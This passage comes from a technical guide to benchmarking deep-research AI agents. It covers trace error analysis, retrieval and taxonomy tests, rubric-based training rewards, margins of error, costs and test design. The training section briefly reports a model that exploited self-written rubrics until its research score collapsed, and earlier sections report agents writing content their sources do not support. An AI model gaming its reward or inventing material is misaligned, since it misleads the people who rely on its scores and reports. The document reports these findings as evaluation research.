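4. Pad some reports with irrelevant text, repeated text and on-topic text that adds nothing. Thirty reports left a margin of about two points in *RubricAtlas*, and it would take about 120 to halve it.
5. Have a judge from another company mark everything again, and treat a lead as real only if it appears under both judges and is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Keep the reports, so that a future judge can mark them too.

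## Reading a score as evidence of retrieval, planning or synthesis

Even with a reliable judge, a score doesn't show where an agent went wrong. A developer needs to know, because a better search engine won't help an agent that already finds the right pages but misreads them.

An agent that answers the WorkTime question with the name of a rival product scores zero, whatever caused the error. It may have planned badly, for example by typing the whole question into the search engine instead of first working out which agency the clue refers to. It may have written good queries, but the search engine ranked the right page too low. The page may have appeared in the results without the agent opening it. Or the agent may have opened it and moved on because it didn't notice the bird in the vendor's name. A correct answer can be just as hard to interpret, since the agent may have known it from memory.

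A weak report can also have many causes, and different causes can lose it the same checklist item. If the artistic-styles report loses the item on Islamic art, the agent's plan may have left the subject out, or its searches may have returned only pages with little detail. The agent may have found good material but lost it when its context filled up, or cut it to make room for European painting. The judge may also have overlooked a short section on the subject.

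To tell these causes apart, a tester has to examine the trace or test one stage separately.

### Labelling the failures in a trace

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read full traces and label what went wrong. On short-answer questions, they tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and MiroThinker-30B, an open model designed for search. Each model had a search tool and a page-reading tool. The table shows both models' results on 100 BrowseComp questions and GPT-5-mini's results on 100 questions from XBench-DS, a Chinese search benchmark.

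| Label | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp | MiroThinker, BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini, XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Poor queries | 41 | 47 | 3 |
| Relied on search snippets | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 20 | 4 | 75 |
| Got lost in irrelevant pages | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Ignored evidence it had found | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| *Correct answers* | *15* | *17* | *41* |

The two models' BrowseComp scores are almost the same, but GPT-5-mini gave up early five times as often, while MiroThinker kept searching and more often overlooked what it found. (MiroThinker's labels add up to 106, presumably because some runs have two.) GPT-5-mini's main weakness also depends on the benchmark. Its results suggest that it needs to write better queries on BrowseComp and keep searching for longer on XBench-DS.

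The error labels don't always explain the score, though. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini had 19 clean runs but 41 correct answers, so at least 22 correct answers came from runs with a labelled error. Only six runs had an error other than stopping early, so in at least 16 runs the agent answered correctly even though it was labelled as stopping early. It may have remembered the answer or inferred it from partial evidence.

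In Yu and colleagues' tests, the judge's instructions include the correct answer and define success as retrieving the information that matches it, so a wrong answer will usually get an error label. These instructions therefore partly produce the close match between runs without error labels and correct answers, which Yu and colleagues found in most of their tests and take as confirmation that their labels are valid.

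They also counted technical errors at each step, such as pasting a web address into the search tool instead of opening the page. The error rate was a poor predictor of the final score. On BrowseComp, about 75% of MiroThinker's steps had no technical error, but it answered only 17% of the questions correctly. On GAIA, according to the paper's table, 28% of its steps were error-free, and it answered 63% correctly. Agents often recovered from these errors by trying something else.

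For reports, Yu and colleagues ran two frameworks, Open Deep Research with GPT-5 and Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash, on DeepResearch Bench's 100 tasks. A report could have more than one fault.

| | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 44 | 13 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Wrote content its sources didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
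| *RACE score* | *53.6* | *48.0* |

The labels suggest that Open Deep Research and Step Deep Research need different fixes, because Open Deep Research loses track of the user's instructions as it collects material, while Step Deep Research fills gaps with invented content. The RACE scores alone show only that Step Deep Research did slightly worse. The judge found unsupported content in 80 of Step Deep Research's reports, yet their RACE score of 48.0 means they earned about 92% of the reference reports' marks.

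Yu and colleagues gave the judge a separate list of errors for each type of task, so it couldn't label a report run "poor queries" or a BrowseComp run "ignored contradictions". This partly explains why search agents appear to fail at retrieval and report agents at synthesis. Unsupported content can also begin with a retrieval failure, because agents tend to invent material when they haven't found enough.

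The short-answer tests also used small models, and the agents that now score above 90% on BrowseComp may fail differently. The two report frameworks ran on different models, so the faults may come from the models rather than the frameworks. GPT-5 was the only judge, and it also wrote Open Deep Research's reports. Adding a second judge and using one error list for both types of task would make the comparison much more convincing.

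### Finding papers and organising them

Another way to separate two stages is to give the agent perfect input for the later one. Chen and colleagues did this for short answers by giving models the evidence documents. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does it for literature surveys. It uses 72 highly cited surveys about language models, each with a taxonomy, a tree of categories that the survey's authors used to sort the papers they cited. The taxonomies cover 3,815 papers in total, or about 53 per survey.

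In one test, an agent gets only the topic and has to find the papers and build a tree. In the other, a model gets the experts' papers and only has to organise them.

Finding the papers is a list task, and agents did badly at it. OpenAI's o3 had the best recall of seven agents, 20.9%, with a precision of 29.3%. Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents, and the best recall was 25.1%. These agents found more of the papers mainly because they returned longer lists, and none had an F1 above 19.7%.

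These figures probably understate the agents' performance. As with criteria taken from a single article, a second expert would have chosen some different papers, and an agent loses precision for every relevant paper it finds that the survey left out. However, agents retrieved the source survey itself in 119 of 504 runs, which could have given them many of the right papers.

Zhang and colleagues score the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether the agent and the experts agree on which pairs of papers belong in the same category. Identical groupings score 100% and random ones about 0%. o3 scored 4.1% on the whole task because it never found most of the papers. On the papers it did find, it scored 39.7%.

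The second figure measures how well each agent organises the papers it retrieved. This favours agents that find very little, because there are few ways to group two papers wrongly. Doubao, ByteDance's agent, had the highest score of this kind, 58.2%, but found an average of only 1.7 of the experts' papers per survey.

When every model got the same complete set of papers, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 34.9%, the highest of the newest models run at low reasoning effort. That score may not be poor, because two people who organised the papers for ten of the surveys had only 22.9% agreement with each other, which means that much of the disagreement is about taste.

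The shape of the trees is better evidence of a weakness. The experts' trees averaged 4.86 levels, and the deepest of 70 model runs averaged about 4. When Zhang and colleagues pushed models to build deeper trees, the models broke categories into fragments, and their trees became less like the experts'. The researchers also compared the chain of categories above each paper. People scored 53.9% on this measure and models 28.2%, but a tree with no organisation scores 27.5%, so the measure hardly distinguishes between shallow trees. After the researchers adjusted for depth, people still did better on all ten surveys, by 13 points on average.

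The models can sort papers into reasonable groups but are worse at arranging those groups under broader ideas. Building a taxonomy is only one part of synthesis, because it doesn't require an agent to decide which of two conflicting papers is right.

### Papers never shown, not opened or not chosen

Retrieval has several steps, and Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, recorded which ones failed on 540 questions. Each question describes one research paper that the agent has to identify. Li and Zhao checked each trace to see whether the correct paper ever appeared in the search results and, if it did, whether the agent tried to search inside it. They made both checks by matching paper identifiers, so their labels, unlike Yu and colleagues', don't depend on a model's judgement.

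They compared several ways of searching. The table shows two: repeating the full question as the query, and writing short keyword queries.

| Outcome | Full question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, paper never shown | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, paper shown but not opened | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, paper opened | 44 | 66 |

Keywords nearly solved the problem of getting the right paper into the search results, but accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. Retrieval failures fell by 269, while correct answers rose by only 37. Most of the other questions that had failed at retrieval now failed at the next step, because the agent saw the paper in the results but never opened it.

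A low position in the list explains only some of this. With keywords, the correct paper was among the top five results when it first appeared for 175 questions, but the agent never opened it for 83 of them. Of the 277 failures in which the agent saw the paper but didn't open it, 167 came from runs that reached a length limit. Some of these may be planning failures, since the agent used up its steps on other papers.

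Agents that opened the right paper usually got the right answer. Agents using keywords opened it for 191 questions and answered 125 of those correctly, but they answered only 8 of the other 349 correctly. Li and Zhao tested whether making the agent read more would help, using a rule that forced it to look inside a paper from the latest results before it could search again or answer.

The rule didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at 24.6% as 60 questions changed from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. The agent made 27% more searches inside papers, but the number of questions for which it opened the right paper rose only from 191 to 199. The 1,720 forced searches reached the right paper for 22 questions, and for 10 of those the agent also opened it without being forced. Counting page reads would have made the agent look more thorough, even though most of the extra reading was of the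 wrong papers.

Li and Zhao ran each method only once per question, so some of those 120 changes are probably due to chance. They used a single model, which the provider could have altered between runs without changing its name. The document collection also made the task easier than real research. It had 3.16 million short records but the full text of only 7,703 papers, and about half of those papers were correct answers to questions in the wider benchmark. The exact numbers may not hold for other systems, but the method should still work. It needs only a trace and a record of the correct document, which BrowseComp-Plus also has.

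### Whether skill at short answers carries over to reports

DEER (Han et al.) describes browsing benchmarks as "one step removed" from report quality. BrowseComp scores could be a close guide to report quality if agents that search well also write well, or they could be useless for choosing an agent to write reports.

Results for Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open agent, suggest that it can be large. For *QUEST* (2026), Xie, Lin and colleagues had four people rank reports from four agents on DeepResearch Bench's 100 tasks without knowing which agent wrote which. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.83 for OpenAI's agent, 2.09 for Gemini, 2.29 for QUEST (the team's own open model) and 3.79 for Tongyi. If there were no ties, Tongyi came last at least 79% of the time.

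Tongyi's last place in the human ranking is partly expected from its short-answer scores, because its competitors were much newer. It scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, while the OpenAI agent in the ranking ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores above 90%. Tongyi compared better with OpenAI's original research agent, scoring 70.9% on the text questions in GAIA, where that agent had averaged 67.4%.

The comparison with QUEST is more informative because Xie and colleagues also trained a version, QUEST-30B, from the same Qwen model that Tongyi is based on.

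| Benchmark | What it asks for | Tongyi | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One answer | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | One answer, from a fixed corpus | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| GAIA (text only) | One answer | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | One answer | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| WideSearch | A table | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

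Tongyi is better than QUEST at three of the four single-answer tests and worse at tables and reports. This shows that two agents of the same size and origin can rank differently when the format changes, but not how often that happens. QUEST was also trained on Tongyi's own research runs after GPT-5.2 had polished the reports in them, so it had better reports to imitate than Tongyi could write.

A correlation across many agents would be better evidence than a single pair, which can't settle the question. In Xie and colleagues' results, seven systems have scores for both BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, and the Spearman rank correlation between the two is 0.93. For the five systems with scores for both BrowseComp and LiveResearchBench, the correlation is only 0.1 or 0.2, depending on which of QUEST's two BrowseComp scores is used.

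Neither figure deserves much weight. The high one comes largely from having very strong and fairly weak systems in the same list. A better underlying model tends to improve both scores, so they can rise together even if practice at one task does nothing for the other. The low one is based on five systems, and the report tests don't fully agree with each other either, with a correlation of 0.6 across the four systems scored on both. These figures suggest that BrowseComp can separate strong systems from weak ones on some report tests, but can't reliably rank systems that are close.

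The H1 model, one of the newer members of the family of search agents that Yu and colleagues tested, is a counterexample to Tongyi. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that H1 had the highest report quality of the agents compared on 50 report tasks, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini. H1's makers ran the test themselves and used an automatic judge, so the result is weaker evidence than a blind ranking by people, but it still suggests that a strong search agent needn't be a poor writer.

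Systems that search more tend to write better reports. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks, found a correlation of 0.76 across 12 systems between the average number of actions in a run and the overall score. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 86 actions and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 took 11 and scored 37.1%. However, more capable models may just be better at both searching and writing reports, and in *RubricAtlas* the link between browsing and report scores was weak and varied with the judge. Longer reports did not always score higher in *LifeSearch*. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro wrote about 12,000 characters per report and scored 43.1%, while Hy4 Preview wrote about 10,000 and scored 49.7%.

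### How the format affects training

The two formats also lead to different agents, because developers train on tasks they can score. Checking a short answer against a key gives a reward of 1 or 0 and takes little enough compute to repeat for many thousands of attempts.

A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

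Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts at a question are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt came very close. The model also learns nothing about how to explain, weigh or organise evidence, because none of that changes the reward.

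Reports need a rubric and a judge. The reward can then distinguish a fairly good report from a poor one, but computing it takes much more time and hardware. Evaluating one response with QUEST's rubrics took about four minutes on average and up to half an hour. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained their agents on 32 GPUs and used another 192 to run the model that applied the rubrics and did other judging.

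The reward also has to separate good reports from bad ones, which took Xie and colleagues three attempts. When a judge marked each report alone, about half got nearly full marks. When it declared a winner between each report and a reference, the agent's early reports almost always lost. They finally had the judge give marks to both reports and used the agent's share, much as RACE does. To this they added a citation check:

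reward = 0.75 × rubric score + 0.25 × citation score × rubric score

A report with a rubric score of 0.8 and half its checked citations supported gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The formula multiplies the citation score by the rubric score, so an agent can't earn marks by accurately citing pages that don't answer the request.

Lv and colleagues instead trained a model to write the rubrics. Experts compared two reports on each of 5,651 requests, and the model earned a reward when its rubric favoured the report they preferred. On new pairs, scoring with its rubrics matched the experts' preference 65.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a general rubric written by people. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another as a practical upper limit. The real limit is probably higher, because the preferred report is the one a majority of experts chose. Under the simple model used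 above for DeepResearch Bench's experts, a perfect judge would match that majority about 92% of the time.

The learned rubrics improved Tongyi's reports. Its DeepResearch Bench score rose from 40.5 to 45.2 in an ordinary ReAct loop, and from 41.8 to 49.3 in a workflow that kept separate notes, a plan and a draft. This is good evidence that the reward matters, since the starting model and workflow were the same before and after. But Lv and colleagues measured only reports, so the agent may have become worse at short answers.

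Comparisons between different systems are much less reliable. The table shows DeepResearch Bench scores from *DEEPRUBRIC* and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Both teams used rubrics to train models of about 8 billion parameters and compared them with existing agents.

| Agent | Main training reward | Score in DEEPRUBRIC | Score in Mei and colleagues |
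|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Short answers | 9.5 | 33.6 |
| WebExplorer | Short answers | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| DR Tulu | Rubrics | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| The team's own best model | Rubrics | 43.9 | 43.0 |

In DEEPRUBRIC, DR Tulu leads WebExplorer by almost 7 points, apparently because of its rubric training. In Mei and colleagues' tests, WebExplorer leads by 2. Search-R1's scores differ by 24 points between the two papers. Mei and colleagues used a simulated search service instead of the live web, and the prompts probably differed too. Each team's model came first in its own test.

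Part of the gap between the two kinds of agent may also be easy to close. The model behind DEEPRUBRIC scored 18.2 with a search tool and no special training. It scored 38.0 after learning to imitate example runs for just 200 requests. Much longer training with rubrics then raised the score to 43.6, or 43.9 with twice as many training tasks. Almost four-fifths of the gain came from the examples, which taught the model how to use the tools and lay out a report. An agent trained on short answers may write poor reports mostly because its training included no examples of them.

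That doesn't hold for every model. In QUEST, training the model to imitate examples improved most short-answer scores but made reports worse, probably because the larger starting model already wrote reasonable ones. Training with rubrics then improved the reports a lot and slightly lowered scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. A version with only 2 billion parameters did well on those two tests but fell far behind on reports.

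Training for reports can also leave an agent weak at tasks with definite answers. DR Tulu scored 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench in Xie and colleagues' table, 5 points more than Tongyi. On Mind2Web 2, where an agent must meet strict requirements and support its answers with citations, DR Tulu completed 1.6% of the tasks and Tongyi completed 16.7%. DR Tulu's much smaller size probably accounts for some of the difference.

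Finally, an agent can learn to exploit a rubric. Mei and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model write its own rubrics, train on them, and repeat. By the fourth round its score on research tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7, and the fifth round failed completely. An early warning was that more and more of the rewards were at or near 0 or 1. An answer key is safer in this respect because the model can't rewrite it, but training on a key still rewards lucky guesses.

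### Which test is evidence of which skill

The table below rates how well each type of test measures each skill and gives one of the main reasons for each rating. "Strong" means the score depends heavily on that skill and fairly little on anything else.

| Skill | Single-answer test | List test | Report test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | **Strong**, if closed-book scores are low. GPT-4.1 went from 35% to 93% when Chen and colleagues gave it the evidence. | **Strong.** Recall directly measures what the agent found, such as 21% of the experts' papers for o3 in Zhang and colleagues' test. | **Weak.** More actions went with higher scores in *LifeSearch*, but stronger models may both search and write better. |
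| Planning | **Moderate**, and only with a trace. Better queries cut "never shown" failures from 333 to 64 in Li and Zhao's test, but accuracy rose by just 7 points. | **Moderate.** Wong and colleagues found that agents left out rows because they split the task into too few searches. | **Weak.** Open Deep Research drifted from the request in 51 of 100 reports and still outscored the reference reports, as Yu and colleagues found. |
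| Synthesis | **Weak.** Tongyi beat QUEST-30B on three of four single-answer tests and lost on both report tests in Xie and colleagues' results. | **Weak**, unless the test also scores organisation. Given the right papers, models still built shallower trees than experts in Zhang and colleagues' test. | **Moderate.** The test asks for synthesis directly, but the best judge in *Time to REFLECT* noticed fewer than half of the faults planted in final reports. |

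## Choosing and combining benchmarks for a decision

The right benchmarks depend on the decision. A developer may want to know whether a new model does better research than the last one, a company may be choosing a research tool for its analysts, and an engineer may need to find out why an agent keeps failing. All three need to know how large a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful.

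### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written, and an agent would score slightly differently on another sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for questions marked right or wrong:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. An agent that answers 70% of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly has a margin of about 2.5 points either way. One that answers 40% of *LiveBrowseComp*'s 335 questions correctly has a margin of about 5.2 points. The formula is unreliable for very small sets. Allabadi and colleagues' agent got 6 of 60 questions right, for which a better method gives a range of about 5% to 20%.

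The margin on the difference between two agents is wider than the margin on either score because both scores are uncertain. Two agents that score around 40% on LiveBrowseComp have to be about 7.4 points apart for the gap to exceed the margin. A tester who has both agents' results for every question can narrow the margin without more testing by comparing them question by question. Agents tend to fail the same questions, and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 5.2 points. On BrowseComp, GPT-6 Astra's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is well within the ordinary margin of 2.2 points, and also within the 1.6 points that a correlation of 0.5 would give.

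Repeating each question also reduces the margin of error. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per question halve the variance. That would cut a margin of 5.2 points to 3.7. Even unlimited attempts would leave it at 3.0, because the uncertainty from using only 335 questions would remain.

### Thousands of criteria, about a hundred tasks

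Report benchmarks can look more precise than they are because they have so many criteria. An agent that misreads a request fails many of that task's criteria at once, so the verdicts on one report aren't independent. A standard correction estimates how many independent verdicts they are worth:

effective sample = number of criteria / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the average number of criteria per task and *r* is the correlation between verdicts on the same report. Sharma and colleagues have 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, or 25.7 per task. If we assume *r* is 0.2, the effective sample is 2,593 / 5.93, or about 440. For an agent that meets 68% of the criteria, the margin is then 4.4 points instead of 1.8. The effective sample would be about 750 if *r* were 0.1, and about 240 if it were 0.4.

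Writing more criteria for the same tasks hardly helps. Doubling the number of criteria per task raises the effective sample size only from 440 to 470, while doubling the number of tasks raises it to about 870.

Data from Huang and colleagues fit this pattern. They scored three agents on 720 tasks and measured how much the scores varied across smaller samples of those tasks. With 72 tasks, which have about 22,000 criteria, the standard deviation was 1.6 points. It would be about 0.3 if all those criteria were independent and counted equally. The measured standard deviation fell to 0.9 points with 144 tasks and 0.4 with 360.

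Published margins of error often don't account for this problem. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that published standard errors are typically 40% to 60% too small.

### Errors that more questions don't reduce

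A larger test reduces chance error but not the error caused by wrong answers in the key. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect agent will score about 95% whether the test has 300 questions or 30,000.

A judge's errors also remain. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of the criteria that a report fails and wrongly fails 5% of those it meets. A report that meets 40% of its criteria will score

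0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 50%

and one that meets 50% will score 57.5%. Both scores are too high, and the real gap of 10 points has shrunk to 7.5. If people mark a sample of the same verdicts, the tester can estimate the two error rates and work backwards: (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.40. The sample has to include every agent, because the judge may be more lenient with some than with others.

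Who writes the test can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write their tasks and criteria, and Claude Opus 5 came first. They then had Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, write tasks on ten of the same subjects. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely, but adding tasks written by the same model wouldn't remove it.

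### What a test costs

The table compares the costs of writing a test, running an agent and judging the results. The run costs come from Huang and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, who studied search-time contamination.

| Item | Total | Per task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write tasks and criteria (Sharma and colleagues) | Over 2,800 hours for 101 tasks | About 28 hours |
| A model writes tasks and criteria (Huang and colleagues) | $1,611 for 144 tasks | $11 |
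| o3 Deep Research writes a report | $307 for 144 reports | $2.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 writes a report | $261 for 144 reports | $1.81 |
| Gemini Deep Research answers a question (Wang and colleagues) | $200 for 200 questions | $1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash writes a report | $1.79 for 144 reports | $0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judges a report on about 306 criteria | $629 for 2,304 reports | $0.27 |

Expert time is by far the largest cost. At an assumed $50 an hour, 2,800 hours cost $140,000, enough for more than 65,000 reports from o3 Deep Research. The model-written tasks are much cheaper, although the $1,611 excludes the tasks that Huang and colleagues built and discarded, and the time people spent checking the results.

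Judging adds little to the cost of running an expensive agent, but judging a report by DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 22 times as much as writing it.

Costs also vary a lot with the task and settings. Perplexity's deep research model cost Huang and colleagues $0.56 per report. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the same product cost $2.22 to $2.31 per query, so the researchers ran it on only 100 of their 268 items. A tester should therefore run ten tasks and average their cost before choosing the size of a test.

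### Tracking a model's progress

A developer who wants to compare successive models should start with a fixed-corpus benchmark such as BrowseComp-Plus, and add a closed-book run and fresh questions for each new model. If the model will write reports, the developer needs a report benchmark too.

A comparison of models should keep everything else the same, including the search tool, the prompts and the limit on steps. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a research framework that used a stored copy of Wikipedia. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.4% in that framework and 57.1% in LangChain's Open Deep Research, where it made about 134 searches per task instead of 10. Claude Opus 5 scored 58.7% on the same tasks, so a different setup brought a very cheap model within 1.6 points of the best one.

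Less obvious settings matter too. In *Jais 3*, the program that runs some of the BrowseComp tests deletes all earlier tool results once the context reaches 95,000 tokens. *Jais 3* also tests some models at high reasoning effort and others at extra-high.

The judge is harder to keep constant. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge for BrowseComp-Plus, but OpenAI will shut down that model in January 2027. A developer can keep using an open model such as GPT-OSS indefinitely.

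A fixed setup can't show how well a new model would perform with better tools or a larger budget. The developer can run the model a second time in its best setup, but should report that score separately. Neither score shows whether users get more useful reports.

### Buying a research tool for analysts

A firm should test finished products, with the models and tools each company supplies, because its analysts will use them that way. Public benchmarks can help narrow the choice to two or three products. The final comparison should use the firm's own past requests, preferably ones with a known good answer. Each product should get the same requests and files in the same week, with the same limit on time or money. Analysts can then choose between reports without knowing which product produced them, while someone else checks the citations and whether each report covers the required points.

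*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) presents a platform for such blind comparisons. In a trial with 17 annotators and 176 requests, people liked GPT Researcher's reports best but approved of only 75% of its intermediate steps, compared with about 90% for the other two agents. The platform's makers think the approval rate was lower because GPT Researcher's step messages were often abstract and loosely ordered. Analysts should therefore vote on the report, not on how sensible the agent's steps look. Agreement between annotators was low, so several analysts should compare each pair of reports.

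A trial of this kind needs more comparisons than most buyers would expect. If analysts prefer one product 60% of the time, a trial needs about 194 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Comparing many products also raises the chance of a false winner. Six products make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the pairs were independent, about half of such trials would still contain a false winner at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more pairs.

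The trial provides little information about rare but serious errors. If analysts find none in 40 reports, the true rate could still be about 7%. It also doesn't show how the next version will perform. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires specialised models such as o3-deep-research, but may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching, which is easy for a buyer who has kept the trial's requests.

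### Finding out why an agent fails

An engineer needs full traces and a benchmark with labeled evidence, such as BrowseComp-Plus. They should change one part of the agent at a time and test it on the same questions. Chen and colleagues swapped the retriever and then supplied all the evidence, which separates failures to find evidence from failures to use it. For reports, the engineer can give two models the same research notes and compare what they write.

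A small sample of traces is enough to find common faults. A fault that affects 10% of runs has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 traces. Estimating the fault's rate takes many more traces, because 3 cases in 30 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 26%.

Counting an agent's actions is a poor substitute for reading the traces. On one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, about the restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 covered 29% of the expected knowledge with searches that returned 112 pages, while DeepSeek V4 Flash covered 46% with searches that returned 43.

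These tests can't show how often the same faults occur in real use, where requests are vaguer and the agent may fail for other reasons. Fixing one fault also may not raise the score much, as Li and Zhao found with keyword queries.

### A mixed test for consulting work

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, published in May 2026, combines checkable facts, a rubric and deliberate traps. Three agents produced 210 responses to 70 prompts, each of which came with two to four files. Each prompt has about 15 yes-or-no checks. A former consultant also scored each response from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format, and a second expert reviewed the scores.

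In one prompt, a fashion company must choose between signing a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million and paying market rates. Paying market rates would cost $4.95 million plus the price of 8,100 tons of fuel. A policy file gives a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton but requires the current market price. An agent that uses the placeholder gets a total of $8.19 million and recommends paying market rates. At $620 a ton, the total is $9.97 million and the fixed contract is cheaper.

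This trap tests how well an agent judges sources, but its check on the final decision can fail an agent that does everything right. The two options cost the same when fuel is about $611 a ton, and the benchmark's makers expect the price to range from about $600 to $650. When fuel costs $605, such an agent will recommend the market rate, which the check counts as wrong.

The combined score weights the checks and the rubric equally, but falls to zero if any of the five criteria gets a 0. To be accepted, a response must have no zeros, average at least 2.5 on the rubric and pass at least 80% of its checks.

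| Measure | o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | **61.4** | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Combined score without the zero rule | **61.5** | 50.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompts won, with ties shared | 24.8 | 18.8 | **26.3** |
| Score on prompts that require finding the missing steps | 46.7 | **65.0** | 19.5 |
| Score on prompts with a strict output format | 59.1 | 12.8 | **68.0** |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

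o3 leads on the combined score because it rarely fails completely. Gemini wins slightly more prompts, and Claude does best when an agent has to work out the intermediate steps for itself. The acceptance rates represent 11, 9 and 9 responses out of 70, so they don't separate the agents at all. On the combined score, only o3's lead over Claude is statistically significant. Some sentences in the paper's appendix still give an older ranking with Claude first, but the tables agree with the figures above.

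Some of Claude's low score may be due to file access rather than research ability. A model that classified the experts' comments found that Claude hadn't read the files for 27 prompts, compared with 3 for o3 and 4 for Gemini. The experts also didn't score the same responses independently, so their level of agreement is unknown.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Idea2Prior* (2026), OpenAI's documentation lists 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for its deep research models, and Anthropic and Google have released newer models. The design is more useful than the ranking because a firm can write its own prompts in the same way.

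### A procedure for a combined test

A tester who needs to know about both searching and writing can combine several kinds of task.

1. Decide how large a difference would change the decision, and choose the number of questions accordingly. With question-by-question comparison and a correlation of 0.5, about 190 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between scores of around 40%. A 5-point difference takes about 750.
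2. Write fresh short-answer questions, have someone else check the answers, and run each model closed-book as well as with its tools.
3. Add about 50 list tasks, and report precision and recall separately.
4. Add about 100 report tasks with a validated judge and a citation check. Write more tasks rather than more criteria, and report the mandatory criteria separately.
5. Have people read about 30 reports chosen at random, to estimate the judge's errors and to look for faults that no criterion covers. They can also read the reports with the most surprising scores, but should leave those out of the estimate.
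6. Record the model version, tools, budget, dates and judge, and save every trace, page and report.

At $2 per run, testing an agent on 190 questions, 50 lists and 100 reports costs $680. Judging the reports adds about $27 if it costs as much as in Huang and colleagues' tests. Writing the tasks and reading the reports will cost far more.

### One score or several

A single score can help a buyer, who has to choose one product, and a developer, who needs to know whether a change made the agent better or worse overall. Anyone given ten separate scores can pick the ones that support the choice they already prefer. A formula fixed in advance prevents this and makes the priorities explicit. The exact weights may not matter much. On the consulting benchmark, the order of the three agents stayed the same under four other weightings of the checks and the rubric.

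However, reports with similar overall scores can differ in ways that matter to the user. On one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, about the television producer Lew Grade, Perplexity's agent scored 38.8% and Grok 4.5 scored 40.3%. Perplexity's report scored 27% for breadth and 55% for depth, while Grok's scored 54% and 30%. Someone new to the subject would probably prefer Grok's report, and someone who needed detail on a few points would probably prefer Perplexity's.

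Averages also let strengths make up for failures that should rule an agent out. A consulting firm can't use a report with invented figures, however well the agent formats it. Testers should report search accuracy, list recall, report quality and citation support separately, each with its margin of error, and set a minimum score for any the user can't do without. If they also need a single score to rank the agents that pass, they should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the separate scores with it.
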